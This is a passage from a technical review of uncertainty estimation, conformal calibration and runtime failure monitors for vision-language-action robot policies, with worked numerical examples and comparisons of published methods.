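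All these results come from simulated tasks for which the VLAs had been fine-tuned, so they don't show whether the models' confidence stays calibrated in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### From mutual information to velocity fields

Many newer VLAs have no token probabilities because they generate movements by flow matching. The policy starts from random noise x₀ and gradually turns it into a sequence of movements x₁. During training, the software blends noise with a demonstrated movement,

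x_s = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁,

where s runs from 0 to 1. The network learns a velocity field, which gives the average direction from noise to movement for each blend x_s and observation y. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the velocity field in a few steps, often ten. Different noise can lead to a different valid movement.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, derive an epistemic uncertainty score from these velocity fields. They call it velocity-field disagreement (VFD). The derivation starts from the many versions of a policy that would fit the training data about equally well. Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the movement and the choice of version:

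I = H(average of all versions' predictions) − average of H(each version's prediction).

If two versions each go left or right around a vase with equal probability, their combined prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each version's own prediction, so I is 0. If one version always goes left and the other always goes right, the combined entropy is still 1 bit, but each version's own entropy is 0, so I is 1 bit. Sampling from the combined prediction would give the same spread in both cases.

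The mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each version's prediction and the combined prediction. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is 0 if they are identical. Römer and colleagues approximate all possible versions with a few trained policies and compare these in pairs. The average pairwise divergence is never smaller than the average divergence from the combined prediction, so it gives an upper bound on the mutual information. This bound can be loose. For the versions that always go left and always go right, the pairwise divergence is infinite, although the mutual information is finite.

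The last step expresses the pairwise divergence through velocities. Both policies start from the same noise distribution, so their divergence is 0 at s = 0. It grows as their velocity fields u₁ and u₂ carry the noise towards different movements. Its rate of growth depends on the difference between the velocities multiplied by the difference between the slopes of the two log-probabilities. For this kind of blend, the slope is (s u − x)/(1 − s). The slopes therefore differ by s/(1 − s) times the difference between the velocities, which gives

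D(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) × E‖u₁(x_s, y) − u₂(x_s, y)‖² ds.

The average E is over the points that the first policy passes through.

This formula gives little weight to disagreement that is small compared with the policies' own variation. If both policies produce bell-shaped distributions with standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the integral equals Δ²/(2σ²). Means 2 cm apart therefore give a divergence of 2 if the standard deviation is 1 cm, but only 0.02 if it is 10 cm.

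In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum over the N steps that generate a movement:

VFD = (1/N) Σ s/(1 − s) × ‖v_i(x_s, y) − v_j(x_s, y)‖².

Here v_i and v_j are the trained networks, and the score averages over several noise samples and all pairs of policies. The software evaluates both networks at the same points along policy i's path, so that two policies don't count as different merely because they started from different noise. The formula for D is exact only for ideal velocity fields, so for trained networks VFD is an approximation.

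Training several vision-language-action models (VLAs) from scratch would be too expensive, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one base model twice on the same data in different random orders. The two policies therefore share the base model's errors, and VFD, like other ensemble methods, can miss errors that its members share.

### Results for VFD and the SAVE training method

Römer and colleagues tested failure detection on a simulated pushing task, on LIBERO tasks with altered scenes and on a real robot arm. They set alarm thresholds using successful rollouts only. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. VFD averaged 72%, 8 percentage points above the best existing method, logpZO, which checks for unusual inputs.

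VFD's advantage in balanced accuracy came from fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% for logpZO. Together with the balanced accuracies, these figures imply that VFD caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%. If a missed failure is much worse than a needless stop, logpZO could be the better choice at these thresholds.

A shortened version of VFD reuses calculations that the acting policy already makes. With two policies, it added 32 to 89 milliseconds per decision in the real-robot tests and reached a balanced accuracy of 70% to 73%. With four policies, it reached 78% but added 251 milliseconds.

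Römer and colleagues' training method, SAVE, also uses this score to help decide which demonstrations to collect. It computes VFD for many possible starting scenes and averages the scores for each task. It then picks tasks at random, favouring those with high average uncertainty, and requests a demonstration from the most uncertain scene in each. The random choice keeps a few odd scenes from taking up all the new demonstrations. SAVE then fine-tunes the policies on a mixture of old and new demonstrations so that they don't lose earlier skills.

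The three tasks on a real robot arm were putting a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations, average success, including partial credit for completed stages, was 47% with SAVE and 39% with the best other way of choosing demonstrations. Each evaluation had 30 attempts, so the gap amounts to only two or three successes per evaluation. In simulation, SAVE with VFD also led by 2 to 5 points with each of three policies.

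Technische Universität München's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes a robot from the same research group that stops when it is unsure and waits for help. In it, Ralf Römer estimates that retraining on uncertain situations reduces the training needed by up to 20%.

### Measuring coverage with a single policy

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, by Keller and colleagues, asks whether a second policy is necessary. Their method uses the policy's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents an observation internally. It compares the embedding z of a new observation with the stored embeddings Z of training observations. Similarity between two embeddings is

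k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The uncertainty score is the variance of a Gaussian process:

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z).

K contains the similarities between all stored embeddings, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With one stored embedding and a negligible λ, the score is 1 − k². It is 0.19 for a similarity k of 0.9, 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5, and close to 1 for an observation unlike the stored one. The formula does not use the demonstrated actions, so the score measures only how well the training data cover an observation.

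Keller and colleagues attach this calculation, which they call a kernel-variance head, to SmolVLA, a small VLA. One head reads embeddings from the part of the model that processes images and language. It scored 500 starting scenes in 0.8 minutes of graphics-card time, compared with 38.8 minutes for VFD. A head on the part that generates movements took 8.9 minutes. The time saved matters most when choosing demonstrations, because the shortened version of VFD already needs fairly little computation during operation.

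The head that needs less compute worked about as well as VFD for choosing demonstrations. After 15 rounds of SAVE, success was 65.7% with this head, 61.9% with VFD and 54.7% with random selection. Three training runs per method are too few to establish whether the head or VFD is better, and Römer and colleagues had reported 67.1% for VFD in the same set-up. The heads also never selected the same demonstration twice, which may account for some of their success.

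Both methods appeared to predict which tasks the policy would fail, but counting the training demonstrations for each task predicted this slightly better. The rank correlation between a task's uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.77 for the head that uses less compute and 0.75 for VFD, while the demonstration count gave 0.82. At the start of the experiment, the policy had seen demonstrations of three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed the other seven, so any score that separates these two groups does well on this benchmark.

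A robot in use also has to distinguish easy from difficult scenes within the same task. After ten rounds of training with randomly chosen demonstrations, the head on the movement part did this best, with an AUROC of 0.61, while VFD scored 0.55. No score computed before an attempt starts could have done very well, because about 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated attempts at the same starting scene. When Keller and colleagues altered the scenes, instructions and camera images, the same head reached 0.79 and VFD 0.75.

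Separate heads can also show which input is unusual. When the software reported the gripper's position with a 3 cm error, a head reading only the robot's own state detected every case. The whole-policy head, which takes less compute, did no better than chance, and VFD did only slightly better. The separate heads did not detect when a familiar instruction named objects that were missing from a familiar scene. Heads that read the inputs after the network had combined them could detect this mismatch.

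### Perturbing the policy's weights

Another way to avoid training a second policy is to make small random changes to the first. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, replace selected weight matrices W with

W′ = W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ,

where A and B contain random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the matrix and σ sets the size of the change. A and B have only 64 columns each, so the software needs far fewer random numbers than if it changed every weight independently. It keeps each altered version for a whole rollout and gives all versions the same starting noise. Differences between their movements then come from the weights. The uncertainty score is the variance of these movements, while the robot executes the original policy's output.

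Lee and Har tested the method in 6,000 rollouts of LIBERO tasks with changes to the objects' positions, the objects' appearance or the surroundings. Using four altered versions of the policy alongside the original, the method achieved an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for measuring the variance between five movements sampled from the unchanged policy.

The method needs no further training, but σ requires tuning. A value of 0.6 worked best for the VLA in simulation. On a real robot with a newly fine-tuned version of the same VLA, the best value was 0.1, and 0.3 did worse than guessing at ranking failures. Lee and Har found the real-robot value using 20 successes and 10 failures, which may be hard to collect if failures are dangerous.

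The results also make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. Action conditional entropy, which measures how widely a single policy's sampled movements spread in space, outperformed the perturbation method in six of the twelve test conditions. In theory, this spread reflects aleatoric uncertainty, but Keller and colleagues found that it was also larger on tasks without demonstrations, so it can indirectly indicate gaps in training.

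### When unfamiliar does not mean likely to fail

Several of these methods assume that a policy is likely to fail where its training data are thin. This is partly right. In the altered scenes that Keller and colleagues tested, changes that were easier to detect tended to reduce success more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79. But among changes that their head detected almost perfectly, the loss of success ranged from less than 20 percentage points to complete failure. For the wrist camera, the head could detect mild image noise that did no measurable harm.

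Lee and Har's real-robot test shows the same gap. They trained the VLA to pick up a green cup and tested it with a black one. Every attempt involved an unfamiliar cup, yet 30 of 50 succeeded. A detector of unusual embeddings was still best at separating failures from successes, with an AUROC of 0.948 compared with 0.862 for weight perturbation. In the simulated tests, the same kind of detector had AUROCs from 0.542 to 0.968, so its success with one robot, one task and one new cup is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

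Policies also fail in familiar situations. Römer and colleagues tested a policy on a simulated pushing task with no unfamiliar conditions, and it failed 80% of the time. Two detectors of unusual inputs had balanced accuracies of 53% and 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. VFD reached 64%, which is better but still poor.

Lyu and colleagues measure the distance between the policy's internal state and the average state in successful runs or demonstrations, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. On familiar tasks, this score had an AUROC of 0.98 in LIBERO's object-handling set but only 0.56 in the set that tests spatial relationships. They acknowledge that the score may miss failures that occur close to demonstrated states.

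Even a high AUROC may not mean that the score warns of failure early. After a robot drops a cup, it enters situations that no successful demonstration contains, so failure can cause unfamiliarity as well as result from it. A score computed as the maximum over a whole rollout does not distinguish between these cases.

Unfamiliarity is a better reason to collect another demonstration than to stop the robot. An unnecessary demonstration takes some time, but stopping the robot for every new cup would make it much less useful. Someone choosing a score for failure detection should test it on unfamiliar attempts that succeed and familiar attempts that fail, and compare it with a simple demonstration count.

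| Method | Extra cost | Access needed | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities | Total spread, often aleatoric |
| Token confidence averaged over rewordings | 20 extra runs, which can be parallel | Token probabilities and reworded instructions | Total spread, with less effect from wording |
| Spread of sampled movements | Several samples per decision | Ability to sample movements | Mostly aleatoric, sometimes also gaps in training |
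| Velocity-field disagreement | A second trained policy, and 19% to 53% more time per decision in the shortened version | Weights, training data and velocities | Epistemic, except for errors the policies share |
| Weight perturbation | Four extra runs per decision, plus tuning | Weights, and some failures for tuning | Epistemic, as sensitivity to small weight changes |
| Kernel-variance head | One pass over training observations, then little for the cheaper head | Embeddings and training demonstrations | Epistemic, as lack of coverage |
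| Distance from normal internal states | One pass over normal runs, then little | Internal states and successful runs or demonstrations | Unfamiliarity, including that caused by failure |

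## Calibrating the estimates and attaching a guarantee

A robot can use an uncertainty score only once someone has decided which values should make it stop or ask for help. When the score is a probability of success, an engineer can compare it with outcomes and correct it. Other scores, such as velocity-field disagreement, have no natural scale, so engineers often use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out examples and guarantees an average error rate if new cases resemble those examples.

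### Comparing confidence with outcomes

Suppose a robot outputs a confidence estimate before each of 200 grasps. An engineer groups the grasps by confidence and counts the successes in each group.

| Stated confidence | Grasps | Average confidence | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 65% | 40 | 55% | 26 | 65% | 10 points |
| 65% to 85% | 60 | 75% | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
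| 85% to 100% | 100 | 95% | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error weights each gap by the group's share of the grasps:

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 11 percentage points.

This number does not show the direction of the errors. The robot is too cautious in the lowest group and overconfident in the highest, where one grasp in five fails instead of the expected one in twenty. The highest group matters most for safety, because the robot would attempt those grasps without help.

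The result also depends on how the predictions are grouped. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that grouping never raises the calibration error above its true value and can hide nearly all of it. Suppose one group contains 50 grasps at 70% confidence, which all succeed, and 50 at 80% confidence, of which half succeed. The group's average confidence and success rate are both 75%, so the measured gap is zero, even though the robot's confidence is off by 30 percentage points at both levels.

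Narrower groups avoid this but contain fewer examples, so chance alone can produce gaps between stated confidence and success rate. If a robot correctly states 90% confidence, its success rate over ten grasps still has a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. Zollo and Zemel sorted 500 attempts into 12 bins, or about 42 per bin. At a 50% success rate, the standard deviation for a bin that size is about 8 points, so part of the calibration error they measured is probably noise.

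The simplest correction replaces the stated confidence in each group with the group's success rate, so the robot in the table would report 80% instead of 95%. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases, without fixed groups. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs less data but can correct fewer kinds of error. Engineers have to test any correction on new attempts, because the first method always eliminates the gap between confidence and success rate on the data used to fit it.

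### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose half of a robot's grasps are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. An estimator that reports 70% every time has a calibration error of zero, and so does one that reports 95% for the easy grasps and 45% for the hard ones.

If the robot asks for help whenever its confidence is below 60%, it never asks when using the constant estimator, and 30 of every 100 grasps fail. With the other estimator, it asks for help with 50 of every 100 grasps, and only two or three of the remaining 50 fail.

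Recalibration can't make the constant estimator separate good grasps from bad ones, because it gives every grasp the same number. More generally, a correction can't reverse the order of two cases if its output never decreases as the original confidence rises. Isotonic regression is one such correction. If a robot assigns higher confidence to a grasp that will fail than to one that will succeed, its confidence in the failing grasp will still be at least as high after isotonic regression.

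### Setting a threshold by rank

Split conformal prediction works with any score, including one that is not a probability. For an alarm that should rarely interrupt a successful rollout, the steps are:

1. Finish training the policy and the score without using any of the calibration examples. Higher scores should indicate greater doubt.
2. Record n new successful rollouts and take the highest score in each, S₁ to Sₙ.
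3. Choose a target false-alarm rate α and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Sort the scores and use the k-th smallest as the threshold q. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity, which means that the alarm never sounds.

For the next successful rollout, with highest score Sₙ₊₁, the guarantee is

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof works for any score distribution, as long as the n + 1 rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the definition of k in step 3.

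Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If all the rollouts, including the new one, take place under the same unusual lighting, their scores may be correlated but remain exchangeable. If the gripper wears out a little with each rollout, the scores are not exchangeable, because later ones tend to be higher.

The same procedure can put a margin around a prediction. If the score is the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions, the pedestrian will be within q of the predicted position with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the margin will be wide.

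Calibrating on successes limits false alarms but not missed failures, so even a useless score can satisfy the guarantee. With a 5% target, a monitor that gave each rollout a random number would raise false alarms in at most 5% of successes, but it would catch no more than about 5% of failures.

To limit missed failures, an engineer can apply the same argument to failed rollouts. If the alarm sounds whenever the score reaches the lowest score among 19 recorded failures, it will miss a new failure of the same kind at most 5% of the time on average. This 5% limit requires at least 19 recorded failures. If successes often score as high as failures, no threshold will meet the targets for both missed failures and false alarms.

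### An example with 19 rollouts

With 19 successful rollouts and a 5% target, k is ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) set their alarms this way in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. A new successful rollout has a one in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19. With 18 rollouts, k would still be 19 and the threshold would be infinite, so 19 is the smallest number of rollouts that gives a finite threshold at a 5% target.

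The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. The robot operates with only one of them, and its true false-alarm rate depends on how high the highest score happened to be. For the true rate to exceed x, all 19 calibration scores must fall below the level that a fraction x of successful rollouts exceed. Each score does so with probability 1 − x, so

P(true rate > x) = (1 − x)¹⁹.

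Half of all calibration sets therefore give a true false-alarm rate below 3.6%, but 38% give a rate above the 5% target. One set in twenty gives a rate above about 14.6%. Over 200 successful rollouts, that rate would mean about 29 false alarms, compared with 10 at the target rate. Running the robot for longer doesn't average out the excess, because every rollout uses the same threshold.

For any n and k, if the score is continuous, the share of successful rollouts without an alarm follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail gives the chance of drawing a calibration set that makes the share low. The Beta result requires independent examples from one distribution, whereas the usual guarantee requires only exchangeability.

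An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% needs more examples. If the threshold is again the highest score, the chance of a bad set is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The general rule in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* by Cherenson and Panagou (2026) gives the same minimum.

| Target false-alarm rate | Fewest examples for the average guarantee | Fewest examples for 95% confidence in the set in hand |
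|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The stronger guarantee also makes the monitor less sensitive. With 59 examples, the average false-alarm rate is only 1 in 60, or 1.7%, and a threshold that high will usually miss more failures. With 93 examples, the engineer can use the second-highest score and keep the same 95% confidence. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used 400 examples to get 99% confidence for a robot that asks people to clarify ambiguous instructions.

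*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) considers a stricter requirement, that the true rate be neither far above nor far below the target. Keeping it between 4% and 6% with 95% probability takes roughly 1,800 examples. When only an upper limit matters, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the target rate, so relying on calibration data alone soon becomes impractical for very rare accidents.

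### When the world shifts

A robot calibrated in one building may move to a darker one, where even successful rollouts produce higher scores. The new scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores, and the false alarm rate can exceed the target.

Römer and colleagues set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the highest scores in the calibration rollouts, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The actual rate was about twice as high for velocity-field disagreement and four times as high for logpZO. A likely reason is that several of these tests used altered scenes.

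Robust conformal prediction raises the threshold to allow for a shift of limited size, by an amount that depends on the kind of shift. If any score may rise by up to r, adding r to the threshold restores the guarantee. If a fraction ρ of cases may change arbitrarily, the engineer has to calibrate for an error rate of α − ρ instead of α. With a 5% target and a ρ of 2%, the engineer calibrates for 3%, which takes at least 33 examples. If ρ is 5% or more, no finite threshold can guarantee that target.

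The main difficulty is choosing the limit. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *When Environments Shift* that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge or data from the new conditions. A limit that is too small invalidates the guarantee, and one that is too large can make the robot so cautious that it finds no acceptable path.

Rahaman and colleagues reduce the margin needed by first adapting the calibration data to current conditions. Their software measures a visible feature of the scene, such as how fast other vehicles move sideways. A generative model then produces artificial prediction errors typical of those conditions, and robust conformal prediction accounts for the remaining mismatch between artificial and real errors. This gives regions around the other vehicles' predicted positions, which the planner keeps the vehicle out of.

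They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and ten increasingly shifted settings. They trained the generative model on five of the settings and held out the other five. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that in 90% of runs the obstacles should stay within their predicted regions throughout.

When the vehicle planned its path once and did not correct it, calibration data from the original setting led to frequent safety violations. Adapted data without a robust margin still led to some. With the margin, safety was nearly perfect and coverage met the target in all ten settings. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions where coverage was poor, so counting only collisions would have made the uncorrected regions look better than they were.

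The method makes planning slower as well as more cautious. Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without artificial data, and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 artificial samples. The simulated vehicle updated every 125 milliseconds, so a real one might have to prepare the samples in advance. The safety guarantee assumes that the planner can always find a path around the enlarged regions.

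A conformal threshold can work well after a shift even without a valid guarantee. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) put a conformal safety filter on a learned throttle controller for a simulated F-16. The filter predicts the next airspeeds, allows for the error seen in calibration, and, if possible, chooses a throttle setting that keeps the aircraft within its speed limits.

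Beirami and Islam calibrated the filter in undisturbed flight, then changed the aerodynamics, capped the throttle, and added noise and delay. The aircraft met its speed requirement in 19 of 20 runs with the filter and in 12 of 20 without it. With a simple limit on how fast the throttle could change, it met the requirement in 15 of 20 runs, and the gap between 15 and 19 could easily be due to chance. The result supports using the filter, but the calibration in undisturbed flight gives no guarantee for the disturbed flights.

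### When the robot's actions change what it sees

A robot that turns left sees a different scene from one that turns right, so consecutive observations depend on each other and on the robot's decisions. Calibrating on individual time steps ignores this dependence. It also allows too many false alarms, because with a 5% error rate per step, a successful 300-step rollout would exceed the threshold 15 times on average.

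Treating a whole rollout as one example solves both problems. The steps within a rollout may depend on each other in any way, as long as whole rollouts are exchangeable. Ren and colleagues do this for tasks with several planning steps, scoring each task by its worst step. The robot can apply the resulting threshold at each step, because the worst score is below the threshold exactly when every score is.

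Calibrating on the highest score in each rollout requires more data and makes the detector less sensitive. Nineteen rollouts of 300 steps each contain 5,700 scores but count as only 19 examples. The threshold also has to exceed the highest score in most successful rollouts, so brief warnings of failure may stay below it. Because the highest score tends to rise with rollout length, a threshold calibrated on short tasks will give too many false alarms on long ones.

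Another problem arises when the threshold changes the robot's behaviour. A monitor that only stops the robot largely avoids this, because until the first alarm the robot behaves as it would without the monitor. But a safety margin around obstacles affects every movement, and a wider margin may take the robot along a different path, where its prediction errors are larger than those in the calibration data.

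Cherenson and Panagou address this for teams of robots by calibrating in rounds. The robots carry out a batch of missions with the current margins, and the software calculates new margins from the errors. It then adds an allowance M for how much the change in margins could increase the errors. If no error can grow by more than M, a threshold of q + M keeps the guarantee. The method requires new missions for each round and enough knowledge of the robots' dynamics to calculate M. If M is too large, the robots again become overcautious.

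#### Adjusting during operation

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop the assumption of exchangeability altogether. Their controller adjusts a setting λ, where higher values make the robot bolder. After each decision, the robot observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the controller applies

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the target average loss and η is the learning rate. With an ε of 0.05 and an η of 0.1, a failure with a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.095, and a success with a loss of 0 raises it by 0.005. One failure therefore cancels 19 successes.

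Adding up the updates gives

average loss after t decisions = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt).

The last term shrinks towards zero as long as λ cannot keep falling. This requires a safe setting, λ_safe, below which the average loss is at most ε over any K consecutive decisions. If λ starts no more than η below this setting, then after at least K decisions

average loss ≤ ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

In the example, if λ starts 1 above the safe setting and K is 1, the bound is 16% after 100 decisions, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary. But it allows many early failures and does not limit the risk of any particular decision. It also requires a safe setting to exist. Stopping can serve as that setting for a conveyor belt, but not for an aircraft in flight.

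Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a crowd of recorded pedestrians. The controller adjusted how much weight the planner gave to distance from people, aiming to keep the robot at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average. At the three highest learning rates, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the lowest rate, it reacted too slowly and hit a pedestrian. An earlier online method, which enlarged the predicted regions around all pedestrians after errors, took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions at every setting tested.

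Even in the successful runs, the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a person, because the 2-metre target applied only to the average. The runs also used a single scene with recorded pedestrians, who could not step aside.

In a second simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt whose speed the controller adjusted. Over 1,000 runs, the average share of failed grasps stayed within the 5% target, and the robot still picked many items. The method suits this use better because a failed grasp does little harm and gives the controller useful feedback. Where a failure could injure someone, the loss should measure something that occurs well before harm, such as the robot coming too close to a person.

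### When an average hides a bad group

Suppose 90% of a warehouse robot's successful rollouts involve cardboard boxes and 10% involve glass bottles. If the monitor raises false alarms in 2% of the box rollouts and 32% of the bottle rollouts, its overall rate is 5%. The guarantee holds, but the staff may learn to ignore alarms about bottles. Similarly, if an engineer calibrates on failed rollouts of several kinds, missed failures can concentrate in some of those kinds.

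Group-wise calibration computes a separate threshold for each group from that group's examples, and the guarantee then applies within each group. The engineer has to define the groups without looking at the calibration scores, and the robot has to recognize which group a new case belongs to. If it mistakes a bottle for a box, it will use the wrong threshold.

Each group also needs enough examples of its own. Five types of object, four lighting conditions and three floor surfaces make 60 groups. A 5% target then requires at least 1,140 successful rollouts in total for the average guarantee, or 3,540 for 95% confidence in each group. Even with 3,540, the true rate could exceed 5% in about three of the 60 groups, because the 95% applies to each group separately.

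Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that making the groups ever smaller cannot produce a useful guarantee for each individual situation when situations vary continuously and the method assumes nothing about the data. To guarantee 95% coverage for a predicted distance in each situation, a method would have to return an infinitely wide range at least 95% of the time. The exact situation never occurs in the calibration data, so it could behave differently from all similar situations. Engineers therefore have to decide which differences matter enough to justify separate calibration, starting with those that could make an error more harmful.

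## Detecting failure while the robot is working

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a robot during operation and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. Conformal prediction can set the score at which the alarm goes off, but how many failures the monitor catches depends on what the score measures. Researchers have based scores on unfamiliar observations, scattered or changing plans, the policy's internal features, and predictions of what the robot should see next.

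### Measuring a monitor's performance

Suppose a robot attempts a task 100 times, succeeding 80 times and failing 20 times. A monitor raises an alarm in 16 of the failed attempts and 8 of the successful ones. Its detection rate is 16/20 = 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 8/80 = 10%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm, is (80% + 90%)/2 = 85%. A monitor that never raises an alarm would classify 80 of the 100 attempts correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

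Detection time is the moment of the first alarm in a failed attempt, usually expressed as a fraction of the task's time limit. Many averages of detection time leave out the failures the monitor missed, so a monitor that catches only obvious failures can look fast.

Balanced accuracy gives full credit for an alarm at the last step, when it is too late to help. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a time-weighted accuracy, in which each caught failure earns 1 minus the fraction of the time limit that had passed when the alarm came. If the 16 correct alarms in the example come halfway to the time limit on average, the score is (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65.

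### Unfamiliar observations and scattered actions

Robot failures are dangerous to collect as training data and hard to list in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a single policy that failed in many ways to put a square on a peg. It dropped the square early or late, left it tilted in different directions, or never picked it up. A classifier trained on some of these failures might miss the others, so the paper's system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successes.

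The best-performing failure score in FAIL-Detect is logpZO, which uses a flow-matching network trained to turn observations into random noise. The network converts each observation into a list of numbers, and the score is the sum of their squares. Observations like the training data produce numbers of the usual size for such noise, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce larger numbers and so higher scores. The alarm threshold changes during the task because normal scores rise and fall as the robot reaches, grasps and lifts.

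Policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes, so FIPER, a monitor built by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions also show signs of trouble.

FIPER uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. It trains one network to reproduce the output of another, whose random weights stay fixed, on observations from successful rollouts. Because the training covers only those observations, the gap between the two networks' outputs tends to grow when the robot sees something new.

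FIPER measures scatter in the actions by sampling a batch of possible movements from the policy, sorting the predicted gripper positions into bins and calculating their entropy. Variance would be misleading here. Suppose half the samples put the gripper 10 cm to the left of a vase and half put it 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 10 cm, and the samples fill two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight positions between those two points, the policy is less decided, but the standard deviation falls to about 6.5 cm while the entropy rises to 3 bits.

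FIPER adds up each score over a short sliding window so that one odd camera frame does not trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. On three simulated and two real tasks, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO. On average, its alarms came 30% of the way to the time limit.

With these settings, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. These thresholds vary with time and have no conformal guarantee for a whole rollout. Thresholds with that guarantee reduced false alarms to 16%, but the detection rate fell to 72% and the average alarm came almost halfway to the limit. Requiring both signs for an alarm clearly helped. When either sign was enough, the time-varying thresholds caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful rollouts.

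### Changing plans and stalled progress

Many policies plan a sequence of movements, execute the first few and then plan again. The new plan overlaps with the unexecuted part of the old one, so software can compare the two. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a monitor built around this comparison.

At each planning step, Sentinel samples a batch of plans and measures how far the distribution of planned movements has shifted since the previous batch, over the period both batches cover. It adds up these shifts from the start of the attempt. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high total. Comparing a single plan from each batch would be less reliable, because the two may differ only by chance when both routes are valid.

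This comparison misses failures in which the robot steadily puts an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled task rarely needs an immediate response, whereas erratic movement does.

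In a simulated task where two robots close a box, the plan comparison caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successes. GPT-4o caught 77% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successes when given a video, but flagged every attempt as a failure when given one still image. In other tests, where most failures involved a robot that stalled or drifted off course, the plan comparison caught only 44% of failures. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes.

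### Reading the policy's internal features

A monitor can also read the numbers inside the policy's network. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted the internal features of a VLA during ten household tasks. When the VLA was failing, its features moved into the same region of the plot whatever the task. In one run, the features entered this "failure zone" after the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE trains a small network to convert features from the VLA's last layer into a failure score. Training requires both successful and failed rollouts, but an engineer only has to label whether each one succeeded, not when it failed. The score is a single number, so an operator can't tell from it what caused the alarm.

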